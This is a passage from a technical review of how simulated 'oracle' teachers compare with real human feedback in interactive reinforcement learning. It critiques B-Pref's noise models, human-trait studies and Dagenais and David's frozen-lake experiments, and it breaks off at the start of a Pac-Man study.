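points of feedback, and a wrong action loses as many. At full availability this is +0.6 for a user who is right 80 per cent of the time, +0.2 at 60 per cent, and −0.2 at 40 per cent. Availability only changes the size of the signal, whereas accuracy can reverse it, and the reversal happens between 60 and 40 per cent. The benefit of frequent advice also depends on how the errors arise. Frequent advice averages out random errors if most answers are right, but it would only reinforce the errors of a person who repeats the same ones.

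In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020) recruited 20 students with no machine learning experience to find out where people fall on this grid. Ten judged the car's last action, and the other ten recommended its next one. The experimenters first explained how to solve the task, then gave each participant one episode with half a second per step to respond. Participants could also do nothing, and they stopped when they thought the car had learned or when they no longer wanted to continue.

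People who recommended actions gave advice on 47.3 per cent of steps and were right 94.9 per cent of the time, while people who judged actions commented on 26.9 per cent of steps and were right only 48.5 per cent of the time. The formula above gives a signal of about −0.01 for the judges, so on average their comments taught the car nothing.

They had heard the solution a few minutes earlier, so ignorance is unlikely to explain their errors. Bignold and colleagues suspect that the feedback was late. A recommendation to accelerate left is usually still correct one step late, because the best action rarely changes between steps. A late judgement, however, applies to the car's next action, and an untrained car changes its action almost at random. The locations of the errors fit this explanation, since wrong recommendations clustered in the middle of the valley, where the best action changes,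 while the judges' errors were scattered everywhere. Judges also gave positive feedback 66 per cent of the time, with individuals ranging from 57 to 100 per cent.

The gap in accuracy is large and statistically clear, even with ten people in each group. The gap in availability is less certain, since its p-value of 0.11 is significant only under the paper's unusually loose threshold of 0.1146.

The simulated users in the persistent-advice experiments were based on these measurements. "Realistic" users had exactly the measured accuracy and availability, "optimistic" users had 100 per cent for both, and "pessimistic" users had half the realistic values. The halving has no basis in the human study. It also means that pessimistic judges answer yes-or-no questions correctly only 24 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing and amounts to knowing the answer and usually saying the opposite.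 Even the realistic users match people only on average, because their errors are equally likely in every state, whereas the study found that people's errors depended on the state and probably on timing.

### B-Pref's imperfect teachers

For learners that compare clips, the most widely used set of modified oracles comes from B-Pref, the benchmark by Lee and colleagues. All of them use one formula for the probability of preferring the first of two clips:

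P(σ¹ ≻ σ²) = exp(βR₁) / (exp(βR₁) + exp(βR₂)), with R = Σₜ γᴴ⁻ᵗ rₜ.

Here rₜ is the true reward at step t, H is the number of steps in a clip, and R is the clip's total, weighted towards the end when γ is below 1. The constant β sets how reliably the oracle picks the better clip. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and as β grows without limit the oracle always picks the clip with the higher total. A third constant, ε, is the probability of reversing the answer at the end. Each imperfect teacher changes one thing about the perfect oracle:

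| Teacher | Setting | What the oracle does |
|---|---|---|
| Stoc | β = 1 | Chooses at random, with better odds for the clip that earned more |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Gives most weight to the end of each clip |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Reverses one answer in ten |
| Skip | minimum reward | Gives no answer if neither clip earned enough |
| Equal | minimum difference | Calls two clips equal if their rewards are close |

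The Myopic teacher represents someone who mainly remembers how a clip ended. In a 50-step clip, the last seven steps count for slightly more than all the others combined, and the first step has less than a hundredth of the weight of the last. The thresholds for the Skip and Equal teachers are a tenth of the total reward the agent currently gets, on average, over a clip of that length. These thresholds rise as the agent improves, so Skip and Equal are rare examples of modified oracles that adapt to the learner.

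The Stoc and Mistake teachers both give wrong answers, but on different questions. When the two clips' totals differ by 0.1, the Stoc teacher picks the worse clip 48 per cent of the time. This falls to 27 per cent when the difference is 1, and to less than 1 per cent when it is 5. The Mistake teacher picks the worse clip 10 per cent of the time in all three cases. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robotics paper that uses both teachers, says such flips produce labels "that no reward function can explain". An occasional reversed answer on an obvious question contradicts the other answers the learner has received.

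Lee and colleagues ran two preference learners on four simulated tasks, two with walking robots and two with robot arms. Both learners did fairly well when all the labels were correct, including with the Skip and Equal teachers. They often did badly with Mistake and Stoc. An error rate of only one in ten was enough to cause trouble for methods that had worked fairly well with a perfect oracle. Label smoothing, a standard technique that treats each label as slightly less certain, hardly helped.

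The Stoc teacher's error rate is harder to state because β multiplies the reward. The same β = 1 produces fewer errors on a task with large rewards than on one with small rewards. Measuring the reward in cents instead of dollars would make the teacher almost perfect without changing the task. So β = 1 does not correspond to a fixed level of human reliability, and comparing tasks at this setting partly compares their reward units.

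### Five traits of human feedback

Huang and colleagues went back to approval and disapproval and defined five traits that an experimenter can both measure in a person and build into an oracle:

- frequency, the share of actions that get any feedback;
- delay, the average time between the start of an action and the feedback on it;
- accuracy, the share of all actions that get correct feedback, meaning praise for the action a fully trained program would choose and criticism for any other;
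- strictness, how highly an action must rank among the available ones to earn praise;
- bias, how much more often the person gives praise than the robot acts optimally, on a scale where 0.5 is neutral and higher values mean more praise.

Huang and colleagues tested these traits on a standard task in which a taxi picks up a passenger on a grid and drops them off elsewhere. The learner combined Q-learning with TAMER, and the oracle was an already trained Q-learning agent. For each setting, they changed one trait, kept the rest perfect, and trained five agents for 2,000 episodes each. Rarer, later and less accurate feedback all slowed learning. Leniency did more damage, and as the oracle began to praise lower-ranked actions, the agent got worse until it could not learn the task. Bias made little difference to the final result unless the oracle gave no criticism, though its effects varied more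 in the first 250 episodes. They suspect that the small grid and long training gave the agents time to recover.

In the human study, a real robot arm had to place a plastic cup over a small ball-shaped robot. The arm had five actions, most of which took 1.2 seconds. The 22 participants included in the analysis watched ten attempts, chosen from five recordings, and pressed one button for praise and another for criticism over about 20 minutes. They then saw a perfect oracle giving feedback to the same robot and moved sliders, one for each trait, until the oracle behaved as they thought they had.

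None of the participants behaved like the perfect oracle. About half did not respond to every action, and nobody responded without delay. They were less accurate than the oracle, and about 90 per cent of them leaned slightly towards praise. Strictness was mostly between 0.5 and 0.7, which Huang and colleagues interpret as leniency. They suggest that people are lenient because they see several ways to do a task and may want to be kind to the robot. Participants differed more in frequency, delay and accuracy than in strictness and bias.

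Participants' own settings were closer to the oracle than their behaviour was. Seven set the delay to 0.01 seconds or less, and eight set accuracy to at least 99 per cent. Thirteen chose the lowest available frequency, one response per action. Five participants said they might have gone lower if the slider had allowed it, so the researchers left frequency out when they compared the settings with measured behaviour. Of the other four traits, only bias matched, with a rank correlation of 0.63 (1 would mean identical rankings). The correlations for accuracy (0.33), delay (−0.15) and strictness (−0.01) were not statistically significant.

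Bias is probably the easiest trait for people to notice in themselves, because they only need to remember roughly which button they pressed more. To judge their delay, they would have to estimate fractions of a second, and to judge their accuracy, they would have to know which action the trained program would have chosen. With 22 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate match between how accurate people thought they were and how accurate they actually were.

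The result for strictness may have a different cause, which lies in the formula:

strictness = ½ × (average rank of praised actions + average of (1 − rank) for criticised actions),

where the worst action has rank 0 and the best has rank 1. Suppose the robot takes its five actions equally often, with ranks 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A person who praises only the best action scores ½ × (1 + 0.625), or about 0.81. A person who criticises only the worst action scores ½ × (0.625 + 1), which is the same. Every cut-off in between also gives 0.81, while feedback unrelated to the ranking gives 0.5. The formula therefore measures how closely feedback follows the ranking rather than how demanding the person is. The robot in the study did not take all actions equally often, so the scores would not cancel out exactly. Still, values between 0.5 and 0.7 could reflect late or careless feedback as much as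 leniency, and then nobody should expect them to match a slider labelled "strictness".

### Which values come from people

Most of the numbers in these oracles did not come from people. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) adds artificial errors to human labels by reversing 10, 20 or 40 per cent of people's clear-cut preferences. The paper describes these rates as realistic, citing earlier literature. But the human labels presumably already contained some mistakes, so the true error rates are unknown.

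| Source | Values | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| Griffith and colleagues | C from 0.55 to 1, L from 0.1 to 1 | The experimenters' choice |
| *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users* | Accuracy and availability from 0 to 100% | The whole possible range |
| Bignold and colleagues, "realistic" users | Accuracy 48.5% and 94.9%, availability 26.9% and 47.3% | Measurements of 20 people on the same task |
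| Lee and colleagues | β = 1, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 | The experimenters' choice |
| Huang and colleagues, taxi task | A range for each trait | The experimenters' choice, independent of their human study |
| *Residual Reward Models* | 10% and 15% wrong | The experimenters' choice, with B-Pref's method |
| *Similarity as Reward Alignment* | 10%, 20% and 40% of human labels reversed | Earlier literature |

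Assumed error rates do no harm when an experiment only measures how many errors a learner can tolerate. The best design then covers the whole range, so that a reader can look up the result for any rate someone later measures. A single assumed rate is less useful. Showing that a learner copes with 10 per cent wrong answers is reassuring only if people make no more mistakes than that, and the human judges on Mountain Car were wrong about half the time.

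Measured values don't transfer easily either. Similar students, given the same task and instructions, were twice as accurate when they recommended actions as when they judged them. A different time limit might also have changed the judges' accuracy. The figure of 48.5 per cent comes from people using two keys with half a second per step, so it would be a mistake to treat it as the general accuracy of human judgement.

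### Faults that come together

Changing one trait at a time isolates its effect, but a person has all the traits at once. Huang and colleagues expect stronger effects when several traits depart from the perfect oracle together, but did not test this. The 36 users on Mountain Car are a partial exception, because they differ in both accuracy and availability. But the two are statistically independent within each user, so a user is no more likely to be wrong when it answers rarely or in a hurry.

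In people the traits depend on one another, sometimes by definition. For example, a person might watch the robot arm perform its five actions equally often, always respond at once, and praise the best two. This person differs from a perfect oracle only in the cut-off for praise. In Huang and colleagues' measures, however, accuracy falls from 100 to 80 per cent, because praise for the second-best action counts as an error. Bias rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and strictness doesn't change. An oracle built from these numbers would make random errors and skip some of its criticism, which the person doesn't do. Silence also affects two traits. Someone who comments on half of the actions can't have an accuracy above 50 per cent, however good their comments are.

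The Mountain Car study suggests that delay causes inaccuracy. An experimenter could model this by delaying the oracle's answers instead of setting an error rate directly. The resulting errors would then appear in the right places, such as the middle of the valley.

Traits also change during training. One participant in the robot-arm study tolerated wrong attempts at first and then gave "more bad feedback to push it to catch faster". In MacGlashan and colleagues' virtual dog experiment, people responded to the same step differently depending on how the dog had behaved before. Availability changes too. On Mountain Car, people gave advice more often in states that the car reaches only after learning to build up speed. An average over a whole session hides these changes, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their model describes differences between people but not changes within one person.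 Their participants also watched recordings, so the robot could not improve in response to the feedback.

An experimenter can build one oracle per participant, using all five of that person's trait values, instead of varying each trait separately. This preserves the combinations that occur in real participants, but not the changes over time.

In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested how much the pattern of errors matters when the number of errors stays the same. They reversed between 10 and 40 per cent of a perfect oracle's preferences on tasks with simulated walking and running robots. The errors were spread evenly over all pairs of clips in one version and depended on the clips in others, for example on how similar the two were or how much force the robot used. The main learner was RIME, a method that detects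 and filters out wrong labels.

Some of these patterns made RIME do much worse than the same number of evenly spread errors did, and in most settings worse than learners with no filter. A test with random errors would therefore have ranked RIME too highly for some kinds of advisor. For the two-legged robot, however, errors linked to force were easier to filter than evenly spread ones. Li and colleagues also invented their patterns, so how well these represent people is unknown. In one of them, the oracle reverses every answer on the pairs that the learner finds hardest to tell apart, whereas a person who couldn't tell two clips apart would guess and be wrong only half the time.

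### Assumed errors in recent work

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts all five of B-Pref's faults to a setting in which people approve or reject single clips. B-Pref's Skip teacher withholds an answer when both clips are poor. The adapted version drops labels at random with a fixed probability, so a missing label no longer indicates poor clips.

Data from people can look very different from these settings. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that human preferences between recordings of a simulated robot hand handling a pen contradicted the task's reward 60 per cent of the time in one set of recordings and 55 per cent in another. The paper treats this as noise and imitates it by corrupting labels on a different task, where all the preference learners got worse as the error rate approached 50 per cent. But guessing would contradict the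 reward only about half the time, so the 60 per cent rate suggests that the labellers may have looked at something the reward does not measure. If so, random errors are the wrong way to simulate them.

*Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026) combines assumed errors with a small check. The agent learns many behaviours at once, and an advisor labels clips by type, such as running or jumping, or as irrelevant. A simulated advisor derived from the task's rewards supplied nearly all the labels. The agent's skills were slightly worse when 10 per cent of the labels were wrong. With more than 50 per cent wrong, the skills were much worse until the experimenters trained them further on specific tasks.

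The paper also simulates two memory faults. Its "myopic" advisor gives less weight to the end of a clip, and its "amnesic" advisor gives more. B-Pref instead calls an advisor "myopic" if it gives more weight to the end. Neither paper measures which weighting is closer to how people judge clips.

For the check, the researchers themselves gave 400 labels in about 20 minutes to an agent moving around a circular room. The resulting skills looked much like those learned from simulated feedback, but the human and simulated labels disagreed 30 per cent of the time. Hussonnois and colleagues attribute this partly to randomness on both sides, but more to a difference in standards. The simulated advisor rejected any path that stayed outside the target region, while the researchers often accepted one that came close. At least some of the disagreements lay along the edges of the targets, whereas an oracle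 with a 30 per cent random error rate would scatter them over the whole room.

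## A comparison taken apart: oracle and human advice on a frozen-lake grid

Dagenais and David compared advice from an oracle with advice from a person on the frozen lake. They varied how much weight the learner gave to advice from either source, but built no errors into the oracle's answers. They concluded that a person who advises on far fewer tiles can match the oracle. *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Dagenais and David, 2024) reports the first version of the comparison. Their 2025 paper reports the second, using the lake as a test case for the software-engineering problem of finding long sequences of changes to a design model.

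### The map, the advisors and their quotas

Both versions use an enlarged lake of 12 by 12 tiles, about 20 per cent of them holes. A run lasts 10,000 episodes, and the agent earns 1 point for each episode in which the vehicle reaches the goal. The experimenters ran every condition 30 times and reported the average total. This total depends on both how quickly the agent learns and how reliable its final route is, so an agent that first reaches the goal after 5,000 episodes loses half the points even if it never fails again.

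The advisor gives all the advice before the first episode, as scores for individual tiles. In the 2024 version, the oracle follows five rules:

- the goal gets +2;
- a hole gets −2;
- a frozen tile with no neighbouring holes gets +1;
- a frozen tile with one neighbouring hole gets 0;
- a frozen tile with two or more neighbouring holes gets −1.

The advice quota is the share of tiles an advisor may advise on. The oracle scores either every tile (a quota of 100 per cent) or only the holes and the goal (about 20 per cent). The human advisor has a quota of 10 or 5 per cent (about 14 or 7 tiles) and chooses which tiles to score. In 2024 the human advisor scored holes and the goal as the oracle did, but could use −1, 0 and +1 differently on other tiles.

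The experimenters also set the uncertainty of the advice, u, to 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, rather than asking the person how sure they were. Every piece of advice within a condition has the same u.

### From a score to an action probability

The software first turns the advisor's score into an "opinion" in subjective logic, an extension of probability that keeps belief (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u) separate. The three add up to 1. The experimenters set u, and the score determines how the remainder splits between b and d. If u is 0.5 and the advisor scores a hole −2, the whole remainder goes to disbelief, so b = 0 and d = 0.5. A score of +2 would put it all on belief, and a score of 0 would split it evenly. A score of +1 would split it three to one in favor of belief, and −1 three to one in favor of disbelief.

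Now take the tile to the left of the hole. Before learning, the vehicle moves right, into the hole, with a probability p of 0.25. The software combines this probability with the advisor's opinion, using a rule meant for two parties who have made up their minds and will not compromise. Since the agent's own policy counts as fully certain, the rule simplifies to

p′ = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − b)).

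With the numbers above, this gives 0.125 / (0.125 + 0.75), or about 0.143. The other three moves have a probability of 0.25 each, so the four probabilities add up to 0.893. Dividing each by 0.893 brings the sum back to 1 and gives the vehicle a 16 per cent chance of moving into the hole and a 28 per cent chance of making each of the other moves. Training starts from these probabilities.

The same advice has very different effects at other levels of u. The chance of moving into the hole drops to zero at u = 0. It is about 8 per cent at u = 0.2, 14 per cent at 0.4, 18 per cent at 0.6 and 22 per cent at 0.8, where the advice hardly matters. At u = 0.8, the probability given by an opinion by itself can only range from 0.2 to 0.4, close to the neutral 0.25.

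A score of 0 changes nothing at any level of u, because equal belief and disbelief cancel out. In the oracle's published list for the 2024 map, 47 of the 144 scores are zeros, so at a quota of 100 per cent the oracle's advice affects the policy through only 97 tiles.

### The 2025 results

The table gives the average total reward in 2025. An agent that moved at random collected 0.03, and the unadvised agent collected 698.

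| u | Oracle, all tiles | Oracle, holes and goal | Human, 10% | Human, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 9,900 | 9,915 | 9,768 | 8,051 |
| 0.2 | 9,686 | 8,949 | 8,538 | 5,288 |
| 0.4 | 7,974 | 5,216 | 6,121 | 2,135 |
| 0.6 | 5,094 | 2,178 | 3,489 | 2,247 |
| 0.8 | 1,503 | 524 | 1,126 | 1,109 |

Advice helped in every case but one, usually more when there was more of it and when u was lower. The person with the 10 per cent quota did worse than the full oracle at every level of u. But from u = 0.4 upwards, they did better than the oracle that marked only the holes and the goal, even though that oracle covered twice as many tiles. Dagenais and David conclude that human advisors with much lower quotas "can perform at the level of an oracle, and might even outperform it".

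The scores at u = 0 are all close to the maximum of 10,000, which leaves little room for differences, so they support this less strongly than they seem to. Failure counts separate the advisors better. The full oracle's agent missed the goal in about 100 of 10,000 episodes and the 10 per cent human's agent in 232, more than twice as many, although their total scores differ by only 1.3 per cent.

### The share of the oracle's gain

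A fairer summary takes into account what the agent achieves without advice. The share of the oracle's gain that the person achieves is

(human − unadvised) / (oracle − unadvised).

A share of 0 means that the person's advice added no reward, and a share of 1 means that it added as much as the oracle's. At u = 0, the 10 per cent human's share of the full oracle's gain is (9,768 − 698) / (9,900 − 698), or about 0.99. It falls to 0.87 at u = 0.2, 0.75 at 0.4, 0.63 at 0.6 and 0.53 at 0.8. At u = 0.8, the human-advised agent collected 75 per cent as much reward as the oracle-advised agent. This figure is higher than 0.53 because the agent would have collected nearly half of the oracle-advised agent's total without any advice.

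The measure stops working when the oracle's advice adds little. Against the oracle that marks only holes and the goal, the person's share is 1.20 at u = 0.4 and 1.89 at u = 0.6. At u = 0.8 the human-advised agent did better than both others, but the person's share is −2.45, which would normally mean that the person's advice did harm. The share is negative because the oracle-advised agent collected 524 points, fewer than the unadvised agent's 698, which makes the denominator negative. The plain difference is more informative here, since it shows that the human-advised agent collected 603 more points than the oracle-advised agent.

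David and Dagenais (2026), in *Foundations for Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, an extended version of the 2025 paper, examine this failure more closely. The oracle's agent began collecting reward earlier than the unadvised agent but stopped improving around the middle of training, while the unadvised agent kept improving. They suggest that a modest amount of very uncertain synthetic advice may help at first and hinder later. Chance could also explain the result. All of the oracle's advice was correct, and at u = 0.8 each warning lowered the probability of a bad move only from 25 to about 22 per cent, so it is hard to see how the advice could have done lasting harm.

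### The same comparison a year earlier

The 2024 version had the same quotas, levels of u, learning rate, and numbers of episodes and runs. Its unadvised agent collected 607 points.

| u | Full oracle, 2024 | Human 10%, 2024 | Human share, 2024 | Human share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 9,386 | 8,908 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 8,511 | 8,608 | 1.01 | 0.87 |
| 0.4 | 7,477 | 4,727 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
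| 0.6 | 2,752 | 2,738 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| 0.8 | 1,454 | 1,908 | 1.54 | 0.53 |

In the 2024 paper, the person outperformed the full oracle at u = 0.2 and u = 0.8, but in the 2025 paper the oracle did better at both levels. The person's share rises and falls as u increases in the 2024 results, whereas in the 2025 results it falls steadily and is smallest when advice is very uncertain. A reader of the 2024 paper alone might conclude that people have a special advantage in that condition.

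It isn't clear what caused the change. For the second version, Dagenais and David rebuilt the software on a different platform and stopped every episode after 100 steps, a limit that the first paper does not mention. At u = 0.6, the full oracle's agent collected 2,342 points more in 2025 than in 2024, which is larger than any gap between the full oracle and the 10 per cent human in the 2025 results. Because the results changed this much between two versions of one experiment, a win at any single level of u is very weak evidence about whose advice is better.

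In both papers, the person with the 5 per cent quota did worse than the full oracle at every level of u, usually by a wide margin. The claim that people match oracles therefore depends on the results for the 10 per cent quota.

### One advisor, thirty runs

The human advisor in the 2025 experiment was one of the paper's two authors, who saw the whole map and knew how the software would use each score. An ordinary user would probably have neither advantage. This advisor was closer to a second oracle with a smaller quota, so the results are little evidence of how well people in general advise.

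Each of the 30 runs reads its advice from a stored file, according to ssm-lab's *rl4mt replication package*, the data and instructions that the research group published with the 2025 paper. The instructions for the 2024 version, *Opinion Guided Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a script can generate the oracle's files, but somebody has to write the human ones by hand. So the 30 runs repeat one person's list, and they show how much the learner's results vary when the advice stays the same, but not how much they vary from one advisor to the next.

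Dagenais and David (2024) acknowledge part of this in their discussion of threats to validity. They had experimented with advice strategies themselves, and they warn that a person might learn to misuse the scores −1, 0 and +1 to get a particular behaviour out of the agent. To prevent this, they set clear scoring rules, the same as the oracle's, although as they describe the experiment, the person could depart from those rules on ordinary tiles. They also mention that a lucky map or a few lucky pieces of advice could have produced the result, but they tried other maps by hand and saw the same trends.

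The 2025 list of threats is different. One threat is that a lucky choice of reward structure could have made the agent look better than it was. The experimenters report that they responded by choosing the least helpful reward they could and tuning the learner's settings in favour of the unadvised agent. The list also includes their testing of only one family of learning algorithms on one software platform, but not their use of an author as the advisor.

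The remedy is to recruit several people who had no part in developing the method, have each write a list independently, and treat each person, rather than each run, as one observation. Averaging the repeated runs would still make the score for each person's list more precise.

### Uncertainty without mistakes

People who are unsure of something are sometimes wrong about it, but in these experiments an advisor at u = 0.8 is exactly as correct as one at u = 0. Raising u only makes the learner give the advice less weight. In Griffith and colleagues' model, by contrast, lowering the accuracy C makes some of the labels false.

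The difference matters because the software treats fully confident advice as correct. If an advisor with u = 0 mistakes a safe tile for a hole, the probability of moving onto that tile drops to zero before the first episode, as it would for a real hole. If the tile is a bottleneck, one wrong score can block the best routes to the vehicle at the start of training. Neither paper's results show how often people would make this mistake or how well the learner would recover from it.

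An experiment on uncertain human advice would need advisors who are actually uncertain. They could see the map briefly and score the tiles from memory, or see only part of it, and state how sure they are of each score. The experimenters could then record which scores were wrong, check whether the stated uncertainty predicted the errors, and give an oracle the same errors on the same tiles.

### Knowing the map without knowing the route

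The oracle has full information about the map, but its five rules use very little of it. Its advice about a frozen tile depends only on the four tiles next to it, not on where the goal is or whether the tile leads there.

In an example from the 2025 paper, set on the small four-by-four lake, Dagenais and David suggest that a human advisor might recommend a tile because it lies on the way from the start to the goal. The 2024 oracle's rule would give that tile −1 because it is a narrow passage with a hole on either side. The advisor and the oracle have the same map, but the oracle's rule scores the tile by its danger and leaves out its place on the route.

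The large map has similar places. The oracle's published advice for 2024 marks every hole, which is enough to reconstruct the lake and count its routes. The 19,184 shortest routes take 22 moves each, and all of them cross the tile in the fifth row and seventh column. The oracle gives this tile +1, the same score as 56 others, including the bottom left corner, which is not on any shortest route. Two rows below this bottleneck, 4,400 of the shortest routes (23 per cent) pass between two holes, and the oracle gives that passage −1.

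The tile between the bottleneck and the passage has a hole on its left, the passage below it, and a tile scored 0 on its right. With the full oracle's advice at u = 0, the vehicle never moves left from this tile. It has a calculated probability of 12 per cent of moving down, 29 per cent of moving right, and 59 per cent of moving back up to the bottleneck. Every piece of advice is correct by the oracle's rules, yet the combined advice makes the vehicle most likely to turn back. The smaller oracle, which marks only the holes and the goal, leaves the three safe moves equally likely.

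This may be why the full oracle had no advantage over the smaller one at u = 0. The smaller oracle scored slightly higher in both papers (9,444 points against 9,386 in 2024, and 9,915 against 9,900 in 2025). When the vehicle cannot enter a hole, scores that only describe how close other holes are don't help. At higher levels of u, the vehicle can still fall in, and the full oracle did much better, perhaps because it also steers the vehicle away from the areas around the holes.

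The full oracle can still serve as a reference level but not as an upper bound, because a program with the same map could give better advice, for instance by computing a route and recommending the tiles along it. Matching this oracle is therefore less of an achievement than "full information" suggests.

### Creativity or choice of tiles

Dagenais and David (2024) credited "human creativity in providing advice" for how well a person with 14 tiles could do, but they did not test this explanation. In their set-up, a person can be creative only in choosing which tiles to score and whether to give −1, 0 or +1 to tiles that are neither holes nor the goal.

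The choice of tiles alone could explain much of the difference between oracle and human advice. An oracle that marks every hole uses much of its advice on holes the vehicle seldom reaches. A person can skip those and use the quota on holes beside a likely route, on the goal, and on a few tiles that lead towards it. Choosing these tiles takes judgement, though not necessarily a person's, since a short program could find the bottleneck by counting routes, as above.

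The published results cannot settle the question, because no condition gives both advisors the same number of tiles. Making the quotas equal would be a start, but the two could still choose different tiles. An experiment with human teachers in Pac-Man removed this difference by having all the teachers judge the same actions. On the lake, the experimenters could separate the possible causes by giving every advisor 14 tiles and the same u:

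| Condition | Who chooses the tiles | Who scores them |
|---|---|---|
| A | The person | The person |
| B | The person | The oracle's five rules |
| C | A program, at random | The oracle's five rules |
| D | A program, along a shortest route | The program, with +1 for each tile and +2 for the goal |

If A does better than B, the person's scores are better than the oracle's on the same tiles. If B does better than C, the person chose useful tiles. If D does as well as A, a simple planner can replace the person, and creativity isn't needed to explain the result. Since the person in the 2024 experiment scored holes and the goal exactly as the oracle did, A and B could differ only on the ordinary tiles. An advisor who used the whole quota on holes and the goal would make A and B identical, and any advantage over C would then have to come from the choice of tiles.

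Conditions A and B need no new human data for the existing advisor, because the advice file already lists the tiles. The experimenters would only have to replace the scores and run the learner again.

### Two advisors, each with part of the map

Both versions of the experiment also include pairs of advisors. In this condition, the uncertainty for each tile grows with its distance from the advisor's position on the map, from 0 where the advisor stands to 1 in the opposite corner. The advisors gave no advice about tiles too far away for it to have any effect. In the later version, both authors took part.

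In "sequential" cooperation, one advisor stands at the start and the other at the goal, so the first guides the vehicle early and the second guides it at the end. In "parallel" cooperation, the advisors stand in the other two corners, and each guides the vehicle on one side of the diagonal between start and goal. The table gives the average total rewards.

| Cooperation and quota | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
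| Sequential, 10% each | 7,552 | 8,078 |
| Parallel, 10% each | 4,925 | 5,429 |
| Sequential, 5% each | 5,544 | 5,037 |
| Parallel, 5% each | 2,868 | 4,131 |

Sequential cooperation won at both quotas in both versions, so this result is more stable than the ranking of person and oracle. The 2024 paper attributes it to where the advisors are certain. An advisor at the start can give firm warnings about the first holes, so the vehicle survives longer in its early episodes and explores more of the lake. Advisors in the other two corners are halfway across the map from both the start and the goal, so u is 0.5 at both. They are most certain about corners that the vehicle doesn't need to visit.

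The result also bears on creativity. With equal quotas, results differed by 900 to 2,700 points depending on the advisors' position. This fits the idea that the value of advice depends heavily on which tiles it covers and how firmly, but the pairs also wrote different lists, so the difference may not be due to position alone.

The comparison of these pairs with the oracle is weaker. No oracle's uncertainty grew with distance, so the experimenters looked for the level of u at which an ordinary oracle or a single person scored similarly. In 2024 they compared the sequential pair that had 10 per cent each (7,552 points) to the smaller oracle at u = 0.2 (7,835). David and Dagenais call the later pair's 8,078 points comparable to the smaller oracle at u = 0, although that oracle's agent collected 9,915. They describe other pairs as comparable to the full oracle or to a single person at u = 0.2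 or 0.6. The full oracle's results range from about 1,500 to 9,900 depending on u, so almost any score will be close to one of them. Finding a match after the experiment is therefore weak evidence that partial knowledge is as good as full knowledge. A proper reference would be an oracle in the same two corners, with the same quotas and loss of certainty over distance.

### When "no significant difference" does not mean "equal"

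Dagenais and David base their 2025 conclusion about uncertain situations on t-tests, which compare the gap between two averages with the spread of the results. They found that the full oracle was significantly better than the 10 per cent human when u was 0.4 or less, but not when it was 0.6 or 0.8. They take this to mean that under high uncertainty a person "does not perform systematically worse than a hypothetical oracle".

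A non-significant result means only that the experiment did not detect a difference. The two advisors may be equally good, or the results may vary too much for 30 runs to show which is better. The person's shares of the oracle's gain were smallest, 0.63 and 0.53, at the two levels where the test found no significant difference. At u = 0, where the share was 0.99, the test found a significant difference.

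The same tests reportedly found no significant difference between advised and unadvised agents at u = 0.6 and above. At u = 0.6, however, the agent advised by the full oracle collected more than seven times as much reward as the unadvised one, so the lack of a significant difference does not show that the agents performed equally. The finding is also difficult to reconcile with the published averages. Totals must fall between 0 and 10,000, which limits their spread. Even with the widest spread that averages of 5,094 and 698 allow, 30 runs per agent would give a t-value of at least 4.2, and about 2 is enough for significance. Either the finding does not apply to the full oracle at that level, or the tests compared something other than the final totals.

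To show that two advisors are about equally good, an experimenter needs an equivalence test. Before seeing the data, the experimenter chooses a margin, which is the largest difference that would not matter in practice. Two one-sided tests must then rule out differences larger than the margin, one for the person being worse than the oracle and the other for the person being better. In the usual form of the test, this means checking that a 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin.

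Suppose the margin is a tenth of the full oracle's gain. In the 2025 results:

| u | Oracle's gain | Margin | Oracle minus 10% human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 9,202 | 920 | 132 |
| 0.2 | 8,988 | 899 | 1,148 |
| 0.4 | 7,276 | 728 | 1,853 |
| 0.6 | 4,396 | 440 | 1,606 |
| 0.8 | 804 | 80 | 376 |

The observed difference is within the margin only at u = 0, so the person could pass only at that level. There, the two advisors can differ significantly and still be equivalent for practical purposes. At every other level the observed difference is too large, and a wide confidence interval would weaken the case for equality. A margin of a fixed number of points would be misleading here. With a 500-point margin, for example, the difference at u = 0.8 would count as small, although it is nearly half of what the oracle's advice achieved.

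Even a pass would apply only to one author's list of tiles. To generalise to people, the test should use one difference per advisor, each between the person's result and that of an oracle scoring the same tiles. The number of advisors this requires depends on how much they vary. If the differences, as a share of the oracle's gain, had a standard deviation of 0.2 and the true average difference were zero, then an 80 per cent chance of showing equivalence within 0.1 would take about

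(1.645 + 1.282)² × (0.2 / 0.1)² ≈ 34

people. The standard deviation is a guess, and a pilot study with a few people would give a better one. But the work would be modest, since each person only has to score 14 tiles. ssm-lab estimates about half an hour of computing for each advice condition, so 34 people and their 34 matched oracles would take about 34 hours on one computer.

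## Several right answers: why people can teach better than a correct oracle

On the frozen lake, the person and the oracle scored different tiles, so the results could not show whether the person's advice was better or just given on more useful tiles. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, removed this difference by having people and an oracle judge the same moves. They expected the people's feedback to be good, though not as good as the oracle's, but it was better.

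### The same moves, 26 people and one oracle

The task was Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets while avoiding a ghost. The player gains 500 points for winning and 10 for each pellet, and loses 500 for dying and 1 for each step. The experimenters made a five-minute video of themselves playing on each of two boards, sometimes winning and sometimes dying. After some practice, 26 volunteers watched the videos and pressed one key for "correct action" and another for "bad action". The first time, the experimenters didn't tell them what pressing neither key would mean.

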